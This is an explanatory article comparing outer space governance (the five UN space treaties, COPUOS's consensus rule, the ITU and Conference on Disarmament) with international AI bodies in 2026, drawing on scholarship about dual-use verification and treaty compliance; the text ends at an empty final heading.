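# Outer space governance as a model for international institutions on advanced AI

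## The space treaties, the bodies that run them and today's AI institutions

Outer space governance is the set of treaties, UN bodies and technical procedures through which states have regulated rockets, satellites and other activity beyond the atmosphere since the late 1950s. No single authority runs it. Five treaties contain most of the law, a UN committee of 110 states discusses problems and drafts new texts, a small office in Vienna keeps the records, and two other bodies handle radio frequencies and weapons. Governments have recently begun to set up international bodies for artificial intelligence (AI), and people who design or judge those bodies often look to older technologies that states had to govern together, including space technology.

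### Why a space rocket is nearly a missile

A rocket that puts a satellite into orbit and a missile that carries a warhead to another continent do almost the same job. Each burns its fuel in stages, drops the empty ones, steers to a precise speed and direction, then shuts off its engine and lets the payload coast. Both need engines, tanks, guidance and stage separation, and they differ mostly in speed and aim. A payload moving sideways at about 7.8 kilometres per second, a couple of hundred kilometres up, keeps falling around the Earth and stays in orbit. At a little over 7 kilometres per second, it climbs far above the atmosphere and comes down some 10,000 kilometres away. A missile also needs a heat shield to bring the warhead back through the air and, to be much use in a war, propellants that let a crew fire it at short notice.

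In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its R-7 intercontinental missile, and in October a version of the same rocket launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. American astronauts later rode into orbit on modified Atlas and Titan missiles. Such technology is called dual-use because it serves both civilian and military ends. Many satellites are dual-use too, since a camera in orbit can photograph wheat fields or missile silos. States could hardly give up missile engineering and still build launchers. The space treaties deal with what states send into space and do there, but not with who may build a rocket.

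### The five UN treaties

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) drafted all five UN space treaties. It drafted the first after the United States and the Soviet Union had narrowed their differences over its terms. Each treaty binds only the states that join it.

| Treaty | What its parties accept | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | All states may explore and use space, and none may claim territory there. They may not station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space, and may use the Moon only for peaceful purposes. Each state answers for its private companies. | 118 |
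| Rescue Agreement (1968) | States help astronauts in distress, and return them and any space objects that come down on foreign soil. | 100 |
| Liability Convention (1972) | The launching state pays for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft, and for damage in space if it was at fault. | 100 |
| Registration Convention (1975) | States keep a national register of what they launch and give the UN the orbit and other basic details of each object. | 78 |
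| Moon Agreement (1979) | States treat the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind, and agree to set up rules for mining them once mining becomes feasible. | 17 |

In these texts, a "launching state" is any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or has its territory or facility used for the launch, so one satellite can have several launching states.

On 1 January 2025, the Outer Space Treaty had 116 parties and the Registration Convention had 76, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). Latvia joined the Outer Space Treaty in May 2025. Malaysia joined the Registration Convention in September 2025 and the Outer Space Treaty in October, according to its delegate in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, an automatic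 transcript from April 2026. The Registration Convention had 78 parties by January 2026. The totals for the other three treaties are from January 2025.

The later space treaties have fewer parties. Every major spacefaring nation has joined the first, but no country that launches people on its own rockets (the United States, Russia and China) has joined the last. COPUOS has not produced another treaty since.

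### What each space body decides

COPUOS decides on texts. The General Assembly created it as a temporary committee in 1958 and made it permanent a year later. According to UNOOSA's *Introduction to the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2025), its mandate is to review international cooperation, identify space work that the UN could take on, encourage research and the exchange of information about it, and study the legal problems of exploring space. Its Scientific and Technical Subcommittee and Legal Subcommittee send their work to the full committee, then it goes to the General Assembly's Fourth Committee and finally to the Assembly itself.

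Since March 1962 COPUOS has worked by consensus, meaning it adopts a text only if no member formally objects. It began with 18 members. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) puts the membership at 110 states, with 62 permanent observers. The paper was written for the Secure World Foundation, which is one of those observers. The observers, which also include space agencies, scientific unions and industry associations, have no say in decisions.

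The committee now writes voluntary principles and guidelines instead of treaties. It issued guidelines on limiting space debris in 2007 and on the long-term sustainability of space activities in 2019. UNOOSA calls such documents "the treaties of our times". The United States prefers this approach. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the Legal Subcommittee in April 2026 that the existing law works and that the basic issues need no further binding agreements. Even non-binding texts have become hard to agree on. According to Martinez, the committee could not adopt its own report at its June 2026 session, so the session ended without an agreed agenda for 2027.

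UNOOSA, the committee's secretariat, makes very few decisions. It services the meetings, advises governments on national space law and maintains the UN's public register of space objects. Its director, Aarti Holla-Maini, gave the following figures at the opening meeting of the Legal Subcommittee's session in April 2026, according to the UN transcript. In 2025, 28 states and one intergovernmental organisation registered 2,636 working objects. Another 2,347 were registered in the first three months of 2026. More than 60 states had asked for help with their space laws. Over the same period, the office lost almost a fifth of its posts funded by the UN's regular budget, because many governments pay their UN dues late or not at all.

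The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, has a more direct influence on what satellite operators do. Almost every satellite needs a radio frequency, and two that transmit on the same frequency from nearby positions can interfere with each other. Every three or four years, the ITU's 194 member states meet to revise the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty that divides the spectrum among different uses. A state that plans a satellite system sends the ITU a filing that lists the frequencies and orbits it intends to use. ITU staff check the filing against the rules and publish it so that other states can raise interference problems. Once the states concerned have coordinated, the staff record the result in a master register, which gives the system international recognition and a claim to protection from interference by later systems. The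 ITU can refuse or cancel an entry, but it cannot fine an operator or switch off a transmitter.

Arms control in space is handled separately by the Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 65 states in Geneva that negotiates treaties, also by consensus. Preventing an arms race in space has been on its agenda since the 1980s, but it has not agreed a treaty on the subject. The UN General Assembly divides the work in a similar way. Its First Committee handles disarmament and its Fourth Committee handles the peaceful uses of space, though the two hold joint panels on space security. Both have an interest in satellites that can refuel other satellites, because the same satellites could also wreck them.

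None of these four bodies sends inspectors to launch sites.

### Frontier AI, training runs and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies and states that build them. Unlike a program that only reads X-rays, a general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract, plan an experiment and, when its developer connects it to other tools, work through a long task by itself. Like a rocket, it is dual-use. A model that finds security flaws in software for the owner to repair can also find them for an intruder.

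An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through a training run. Their computers feed the model text and other data, compare its prediction of what comes next with what actually does, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across trillions of words. Further training rewards the model for useful answers and correctly completed tasks. The result is a file of weights, which the developer can keep on its own machines and sell access to, or publish for anyone to download.

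Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure the total for a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The European Union's AI Act uses this count as a legal threshold: above 10^25 FLOP, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A single advanced AI chip performing about 10^15 operations per second would need more than 300 years to reach that threshold. Ten thousand such chips could reach it in under 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent or so of full speed. This is why frontier training happens in large data centres with specialised chips, and why so few organisations can do it.

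The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent, according to a UN panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The panel also found that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, and that reliable methods of controlling them lag behind.

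### The international AI bodies in December 2026

Five international AI arrangements matter most for the comparison with space. Two belong to the UN, one is led by China, one is led by the United States, and the fifth is a channel between those two countries. None can inspect a data centre or a developer, or impose a sanction. Even within the United States, early government access to new models is voluntary. According to Tanner and colleagues, an executive order of June 2026 lets companies offer the government up to 30 days of access before release and rules out any compulsory licence.

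The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the UN's source of evidence on AI. It has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel has a three-year remit and publishes an annual report, as well as shorter briefs between reports on subjects such as child safety. It presented its first report in July 2026. The co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

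The report went to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, AI's nearest equivalent to COPUOS in breadth, since all 193 UN member states can take part. Companies, scientists and civil society groups also attend. The General Assembly set up the Dialogue by resolution, and it held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A second will follow in New York in May 2027, the last its present mandate provides for. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot bind anyone. The consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions, which were divided in a way COPUOS delegates would find familiar, with governments giving priority to help with building their own capacity and most other groups to safety.

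China's project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, adds that WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai and that the UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony. On paper, WAICO is the most formal of the five because it rests on an agreement between states. Its broad aims are to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", but it has no means of enforcing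 them.

Pax Silica, which the US State Department coordinates, is narrower. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing the supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The group has money and market access. Tanner and colleagues report a call for projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a trial in Panama's ports of a system to speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals. Countries can join both the American and Chinese groups, as Kazakhstan has. Kazakhstan is also a party to all five space treaties.

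The United States and China also have their own AI dialogue, which President Trump and President Xi agreed on at their summit in September 2026, along with a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House's summary of the summit, both sides will now refer to AI as "super intelligence". The dialogue covers the technology's risks and benefits, and the White House said the next meeting would take place by November. The dialogue has only two members, but together they hold about nine-tenths of the computing power that the UN panel counted.

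## Judging whether space is a fair comparison for AI

The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies with large nuclear arsenals when they agreed on the Outer Space Treaty. Verity Harding, a former global head of policy at Google DeepMind who now directs a project on AI and geopolitics at the University of Cambridge, sees this as a good reason to study the treaty. In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) called the 1960s "at least as unsafe and complicated as today's world". She argued that if rivals could agree on principles then, people who think a global agreement on AI is impossible should be more hopeful.

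She also thinks it helped that the treaty was short. Its drafters wrote down what they could agree on and left out the rest, so states had a common framework before anyone walked on the Moon. She calls its limited nature "a feature and not a flaw". She admits that this approach had drawbacks, since the drafters did not foresee cheap launches or companies like SpaceX, and their text is little help with debris. She concedes slightly too much about companies, because the treaty does make each state responsible for what its private firms do in space. Four years later, in *AI Needs You*, Harding discussed the space race alongside the histories of in vitro fertilisation and the internet, and rejected the usual comparison between AI and the atomic bomb.

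The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, during the Cold War. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments and given them a strong reason to limit nuclear risks, which probably helped the negotiators. The treaty's timing is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that rivals could agree on AI. They would need to fear the same danger, and hostile governments don't necessarily share such a fear.

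Zia Khan, who led the Rockefeller Foundation's work on technology and innovation, raised two other doubts in Quartz. The first is that businesses already use algorithms everywhere, whereas hardly anyone used rockets in the 1960s. The second is that rules go out of date, so leaders also need a body that can adjust them. Space has had such a body all along in COPUOS, but it has not produced a treaty since 1979, which shows that a standing committee, even if necessary, is not enough.

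### Chesterman's objections

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, is more sceptical. Harding's book describes AI as "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms", as space once was. Chesterman replies in his review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026, first circulated in 2025) that neither field was ever truly blank. History supports him. By 1967 satellites had been crossing other countries' territory for nine years with little protest, and the UN General Assembly had already adopted a declaration of principles. AI has its own earlier texts, including principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. But this objection only partly weakens the comparison, because the drafters of the 1967 treaty built on existing practice and the designers of an AI institution could do the same.

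He also finds space an odd model for public control of a technology, because private interests now drive it and Elon Musk, a leading figure in AI, dominates the American programme. That is a fair description of space today, but not in 1967. The early treaty is therefore a poorer guide to AI than the decades since, which show how rules written for governments work once companies do most of the launching.

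Chesterman contrasts AI, which he calls "amorphous" and hard to contain, with nuclear energy, a well-defined set of techniques using specific materials. AI differs from rockets in the same way, because rockets are specific machines that need specific factories. The contrast is weaker for frontier training, which happens only in large data centres. AI's diffuseness is therefore a strong objection to rules on how people use AI and a weaker one to rules on how developers train the largest models.

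He would have chosen other precedents, such as the limits on weapons of mass destruction. Those weapons have mostly stayed unused and in the hands of states. He also notes that Harding's story depends heavily on exceptional leaders, Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson. An institution that works only under such leaders is a poor model, and Harding herself writes that today's leaders have neither the will nor the capacity to do the same.

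### Telling military from civilian uses

Any two technologies are alike in some ways, so arguments about whether space is a fair comparison for AI can go on for a long time. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe take a more exact approach in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, splitting some into periods to make 29 cases, and asked which ones states had managed to limit by agreement. They explain much of the pattern with two variables.

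The first is distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions come from different production lines, where states deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. If the two are hard to tell apart, an agreement needs closer monitoring.

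The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. Integration matters because inspecting a widely used technology can reveal information beyond what the inspectors came to check. Inspectors at a drone factory could learn the designs of many other military and commercial drones, whereas a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks.

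| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: satellites before 1970, long-range rockets after 1970 | Modest prospects: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Modest prospects: nuclear technology, long-range rockets before 1970 | "Dead zone": satellites after 1970, drones, cyber weapons |

Space launchers became easier to tell apart from missiles over time, which helped arms control. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence could find the main Soviet launch facilities but could not tell the space programme from the missile force, since both used the same boosters and pads. The United States asked to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet military kept its missiles in hardened underground silos, while space launchers had grown larger and still flew from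 well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the two sides then agreed limits on missiles that each could check with its own satellites, radar and other instruments (known as "national technical means").

Satellites, by contrast, became harder to cover with arms control. Early ones did very little, and American analysts were confident that they could spot a bomb in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections there. In the 1970s, satellites began to support ordinary military operations, and companies began to sell satellite services. New spacecraft could dock with satellites, which raised the same worry that refuelling craft raise today. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons (weapons made to damage, destroy or disable a satellite), the Soviets wanted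 the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. American officials insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. Three sets of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration gave the same two reasons as Vaynman and Volpe: nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and inspections would reveal too much.

Frontier models look even harder to control. The same weights can help an accountant or an intelligence officer, and converting a model from civilian to military use may take only new instructions. Integration is also high, because a general-purpose model can go into almost any office or weapons programme. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They suggest that states agree to limit behaviour, such as how they use AI, rather than possession. Under such an agreement, however,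 other states can respond only after someone has done the damage.

Their account of the past is more secure than this forecast. Only two of the 29 cases fall in the most favourable box, and both come from rocketry and space. The Outer Space Treaty is part of the evidence for the theory, so it cannot also be an independent test of it. Vaynman and Volpe also excluded components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons. They call AI an enabling technology, so their own rules might have excluded it from the study.

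An AI agreement may not need to separate military from civilian uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban parties from developing superintelligence for any purpose. A cap on the compute used in a training run would also apply whatever the purpose. Inspectors would still have the difficult task of telling a forbidden training run from other heavy computing, but they would not need to know who planned to use the model. Changing the rule would help less with secrecy, because an inspector inside a data centre could still learn commercial or military secrets.

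### Space in 1967 and frontier AI now

| | Space when states signed the treaty | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | Three states had launched a satellite on their own rockets | A small number of companies, mostly American or Chinese |
| Who pays | Governments | Mostly investors and customers |
| What outsiders can see | Launches, and most large objects in orbit | Large data centres, but not what the chips are computing |
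| Ease of copying | Years of engineering, even with good plans | Training is expensive, but copying finished weights is cheap |
| Speed | A little over nine years from Sputnik to the treaty | The capacity of agents for software tasks doubles every four to seven months |

Space and AI are most alike in the number of actors. In both fields, two rival countries are far ahead, and an agreement between them would cover most of the activity.

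AI differs from early space exploration in who funds it. NASA took more than 4 per cent of American federal spending in 1966, and the governments negotiating space treaties were bargaining over their own programmes. In AI, Chesterman notes that companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford University's count by 2022. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, about what Google spent on its subsidiary DeepMind alone. A government that signs an AI treaty is therefore making commitments mostly about systems built by companies.

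The comparison with space is weakest on copying. Someone who steals a rocket engine design still has to build a factory, whereas anyone with enough chips can run stolen model weights. Training also gets cheaper over time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $100,000 in six years. Rules that cover only the largest training runs would therefore miss increasingly capable models unless the threshold kept falling.

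The pace of AI development also matters to the comparison. If the capacity of AI agents kept doubling at its present rate for as long as it took to get from Sputnik to the Outer Space Treaty, it would double between 16 and 28 times. Nobody can be sure that this rate will continue, but negotiators working at the pace of the 1960s could easily finish with rules for technology that was already obsolete.

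### What other precedents already teach

Most proposals for international AI institutions start somewhere other than space. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the work that starts from nuclear weapons, and mentions rival models in civil aviation, climate science, particle physics, finance and other fields. Ho and colleagues show how a designer might use several at once. They propose:

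- a commission to establish what experts know, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change;
- a body to set safety standards and perhaps monitor them, like the civil aviation and atomic energy agencies;
- a partnership to spread access to AI, like Gavi, which helps poorer countries obtain vaccines;
- a joint safety research project, like the particle physics laboratory CERN.

They warn that fast progress would make it hard for the standards body to keep up.

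For security agreements, the reviews put most weight on verification, which means gathering and assessing evidence of whether parties comply. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sensitive exports. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors revealed it. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have done better, though with outside help. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then confirmed the violations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise treats the nuclear and chemical regimes as the strongest precedents for enforceable promises on AI.

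Inspection on that scale needs political support, and Chesterman sees none for an AI version of the IAEA. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an AI agency.

There is also a case against putting everything into one large organisation. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use trade talks to show how slow international negotiations can become. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to cut tariffs by 38 per cent. Cihon and colleagues add that negotiations over new technologies are especially hard when a few states have much more at stake than others or companies know far more than governments. Both are true of AI. They conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than a scattered set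 of smaller ones.

Space fills a gap in this literature. Wasil and colleagues include no space agreement, and none of the organisations that Ho and colleagues take as models for their four institutions is a space body. The nuclear and chemical regimes depend on inspectors, which AI diplomacy lacks at present. The space bodies have worked without inspectors for more than 60 years. States have kept a common register of space objects, shared out radio frequencies and accepted responsibility for their companies' activities in space, and for a time many of them jointly owned a satellite network through Intelsat. Space therefore offers little guidance on how to run inspections, but much more on what governments will do for one another without them.

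### Why a good record can mislead

Even a mechanism that states have always respected may not be worth copying, because states tend to write treaties they expect to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised this selection problem in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were replying to several scholars who had concluded in the early 1990s that enforcement matters little, since states mostly keep their treaties although nobody punishes violations.

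Their example is a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt local orchestras. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and 15 in a district that made no cuts. The musicians make about the same number of mistakes in both districts, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not considered that her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

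What she should have measured is difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation: how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They then show why depth needs enforcement, using a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff if they had no treaty. Let C be what a country gains in each period when both keep an agreed cut, and D what it gains in a period when it cheats and the other does not. Both are relative to having no treaty. If the victim responds to cheating by abandoning the treaty for n periods, the deal holds as long as

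D − C ≤ C × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

The left side is the immediate profit from cheating, and the right side is the cooperation lost as a result, with later losses counting slightly less because δ is set at 0.95. As the agreed cut gets bigger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. In the paper's example, a 5 per cent cut needs a punishment of two periods, and even a permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

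The SALT agreements show what difference this makes. Vaynman and Volpe consider them a success, made possible because missiles had become easy to tell from launchers. Downs and colleagues point out that the agreements required little. The first froze the number of land-based missile launchers at the existing level, apart from those the Soviet Union was already building. The second left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Oil tankers offer a contrast. Tankers broke international limits on dumping oil at sea for more than 20 years. After 1978, new rules required them to install special ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator some $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

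Depth is hard to measure because it depends on a guess about what states would otherwise have done. The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race cut weapons sharply without any enforcement provisions, which looks like evidence against Downs and colleagues. They reply that the collapse of the Soviet system would have changed Soviet behaviour anyway. They may be right, but a critic could fairly object that this reply makes their theory hard to refute.

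The superpowers may have kept their promises about space because they had little wish to break them. Nuclear weapons in orbit, for instance, would have added little to the missiles they already had on the ground. Even if so, Harding could still be right that a modest treaty was worth having early. But her argument also depends on that treaty being a foundation for something more, and the later record is discouraging. Few states have joined the Moon Agreement, which has more demanding terms.

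### Four questions and four verdicts

A designer who wants to borrow a mechanism from space can therefore ask:

1. What problem did the mechanism solve?
2. What made it work?
3. Does AI share that condition?
4. Was it ever put under strain, in the sense that a state or company stood to gain by breaking the rule?

The answers lead to one of four transfer verdicts. A mechanism with several parts may need more than one.

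- It worked and carries over to AI. People had reasons to break the rule and mostly kept it, and whatever held them to it exists for AI as well.
- It worked under conditions AI lacks. The record is good, but it depended on something like visible launches or government ownership that frontier AI doesn't offer.
- It failed. States ignored the mechanism, broke its rules or could not agree on how to use it. The cause still matters, because AI may not share it.
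- It was never tested. Nobody had much to gain by breaking the rule, or the event it was meant for has not happened. A perfect record of compliance doesn't change this verdict.

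## Convening the negotiators and choosing how they decide

The UN's first committee on outer space, which the General Assembly created in December 1958, never met with all its members. Only three of the 18, the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Poland, belonged to the Soviet bloc, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. They would have lost any contested vote, so they boycotted the meetings. India and the United Arab Republic, then a union of Egypt and Syria, also stayed away. The committee wrote its 1959 report on space law without the Soviet Union, one of only two countries that had launched a satellite.

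### How COPUOS gave up voting

The General Assembly tried again in December 1959 with a permanent committee of 24 states, COPUOS. The Soviet bloc was still a minority, with seven members, and the two sides argued over officers and voting for nearly two years. The committee first met on 27 November 1961.

On 19 March 1962 the committee's chairman, Franz Matsch of Austria, read out a procedure that the members had agreed in private. They would aim to reach agreement "without need for voting", according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the Second Meeting* (1962). Matsch asked for objections and heard none. This aim, stated in a meeting record and not required by any treaty, is the most important rule in space diplomacy. At the same meeting, the American delegate, Francis Plimpton, said that two years of "dangerous stalemate" were over. He also pointed out that this was the first time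 governments had met to plan cooperation in space with every country able to launch present.

The United States gave up a voting majority to get the Soviet Union to attend. This concession looked better as the decade went on, because before long Washington couldn't count on winning votes either. UN membership rose from 82 in 1958 to 123 in 1967, mostly through newly independent states, according to the history *The Province of All Mankind*.

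### When to start writing rules

Lawyers in the late 1950s disagreed about whether it was too early for space law. Chester Ward, the US Navy's chief lawyer, compared drafting it then to writing a highway code without knowing how modern cars perform. The State Department's legal adviser, Loftus Becker, thought that hasty rules would cause conflict, and he saw no need for them while states were tolerating satellites overhead. Others worried about waiting too long because of what had happened with the atomic bomb. Governments had failed to put it under international control in the 1940s, and by the time they tried again they were in an arms race.

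Governments started with non-binding resolutions in the UN General Assembly. A 1961 resolution recommended that states treat space as free for all to explore and make no territorial claims there. In October 1963 the Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and in December it adopted a declaration of legal principles, which covered liability for damage and help for astronauts. These resolutions gave diplomats wording that both superpowers had already accepted.

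The Legal Subcommittee made almost no progress toward a treaty in 1965. Gaither (1965), in *Report of the United States Delegation to the Legal Sub-Committee*, attributed this to Soviet unwillingness to reach new agreements with Washington during the Vietnam War.

While the war continued, the Soviet Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon early in 1966, and an American craft followed within months. The State Department worried that people might land there before any treaty banned territorial claims. Nobody knew which country would land people first, so each had a reason to accept a ban that would also bind its rival.

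### Seven months of bargaining in 1966

President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966. Four days later the American ambassador to the UN, Arthur Goldberg, called on his Soviet counterpart to discuss it, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 16 June 1966 from the Permanent Representative* (1966). On 30 May the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a similar agreement, and on 16 June both governments submitted drafts.

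According to *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967), an account by two NASA lawyers, the Soviet Union had wanted to wait for the General Assembly's autumn session but changed its mind within a day. Talks began on 12 July, the date the United States wanted, in Geneva, the Soviet Union's choice. All 28 members of the Legal Subcommittee took part. Goldberg later recalled that the superpowers already agreed on 80 per cent of the text. The ban on national claims took the subcommittee only a few minutes. The remaining disputes were mostly about access and information.

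| Issue | American position | Soviet position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Moon and other celestial bodies only | All of outer space | All of outer space |
| Visits to bases on the Moon | Full access at all times | Access on a basis of reciprocity | Reciprocity, with reasonable advance notice |
| Satellite-tracking stations abroad | Each host country decides whom to admit | A host that admits one party's station must admit the others' | Each host decides, after considering requests |
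| Reports on space activities | A duty to report to the UN | No such duty | A duty to report as far as "feasible and practicable" |

Smaller countries affected two of these results. India, Austria, Japan, France and Mexico supported the wider scope, and the United States gave way. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia opposed the Soviet demand on tracking stations because they had made their own arrangements with the United States. In September the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, warned Soviet diplomats that if they insisted on it, the two superpowers might be the only countries to sign. The Soviet Union then dropped the demand in exchange for reciprocity on the Moon.

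Countries without space programmes got less of what they wanted. Brazil wanted the binding articles, not just the preamble, to include a promise that space activities would benefit all countries, whatever their level of development. It succeeded, but Goldberg later told the US Senate that the article only stated general goals and that sharing any particular satellite would need a separate agreement. India failed to extend the weapons ban to conventional arms. Liberia's president, William Tubman, wanted a moratorium on space exploration of up to ten years because he thought humanity's knowledge had outrun its understanding, but neither superpower stopped. People now make much the same argument as Tubman's for pausing AI.

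The Soviet Union gained a treaty that covered all of space, and it could refuse unrestricted inspection of its future Moon bases. The United States kept its reconnaissance satellites closed to Soviet inspectors and showed that it could still make deals with Moscow during the Vietnam War. Each received an assurance that the other would not claim the Moon. Neither country had to give up much military work. General Earle Wheeler, who chaired the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that he expected the treaty to lead to more military work, partly because the United States would need better satellites to check on the Soviets.

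Negotiators announced agreement on 8 December 1966, and the General Assembly approved the text unanimously on 19 December. The US Senate later consented by 88 votes to none. Seven months is very fast for a treaty, but the negotiators were finishing work that began with the 1961 resolution. Requiring consensus also added little difficulty, because any useful treaty needed both superpowers anyway, and hardly any other member had a space programme to protect.

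### What consensus has produced since 1979

COPUOS now has about four times as many members as in 1966. In 2025, 81 of its 104 members attended that year's session, according to the National Space Society's *Key Themes from the 68th Session of COPUOS* (2025). In 2026, 84 of 110 attended, and four more countries applied to join. Martinez argues that this growth makes the committee more legitimate but also slows it down and weakens its agreements.

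The committee's size can't be the whole explanation, because COPUOS had only 47 members when it finished its last treaty, the Moon Agreement, in 1979. COPUOS adopted that treaty by consensus, but consensus among diplomats does not commit the ministries and parliaments at home, and most of the governments concerned decided not to join.

The committee's main recent achievement is a set of 21 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities. A working group, which Martinez chaired for most of its existence, began work on them in 2010. It had agreed on 12 by 2016 and another nine by 2018, and COPUOS adopted the full set in 2019. One guideline is for states to share contact details for satellite operators and information on orbits, and another is to check for possible collisions during every phase of controlled flight. These are modest measures, and all the guidelines are voluntary.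 In interviews for *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler 2025), officials at several national space agencies said they weigh the costs and benefits of following them. In June 2026, an expert group still could not agree on recommendations for carrying out the two guidelines on contact details and collision checks.

That was one of several failures at the June 2026 session. Delegates could not agree on a work plan for the sustainability group, or on holding a UN space summit in 2027 for the Outer Space Treaty's sixtieth anniversary. They also argued over the term "developing countries", which the United States had rejected in February, proposing "countries in special situations" instead. China and several others insisted on the old term, and no compromise wording won consensus. The UN's shortage of money added to the difficulty. It cut the session from eight days to seven, and some documents were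 not available in all the official languages until the last afternoon. The members then failed to adopt their report, and with it the 2027 agenda, though they had adopted a report and an agenda a year earlier. Italy, which holds the chair, had to take up the agenda in further talks.

The Conference on Disarmament, the 65-state forum in Geneva, has done worse. It last negotiated a treaty in 1996, a ban on all nuclear tests, and India blocked its adoption. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. The treaty has still not entered into force, because it requires ratification by a list of nuclear-capable states that includes India. Since 1996 the conference has mostly failed even to start negotiations, because it also needs consensus on each year's programme of work, which lets any member veto a subject as well as a text. Around 2000, China would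 not allow talks on material for nuclear weapons unless talks on space weapons began too, and the United States did not want those. Russia and China have since proposed their own treaty on space weapons, without success.

### What happens when states vote

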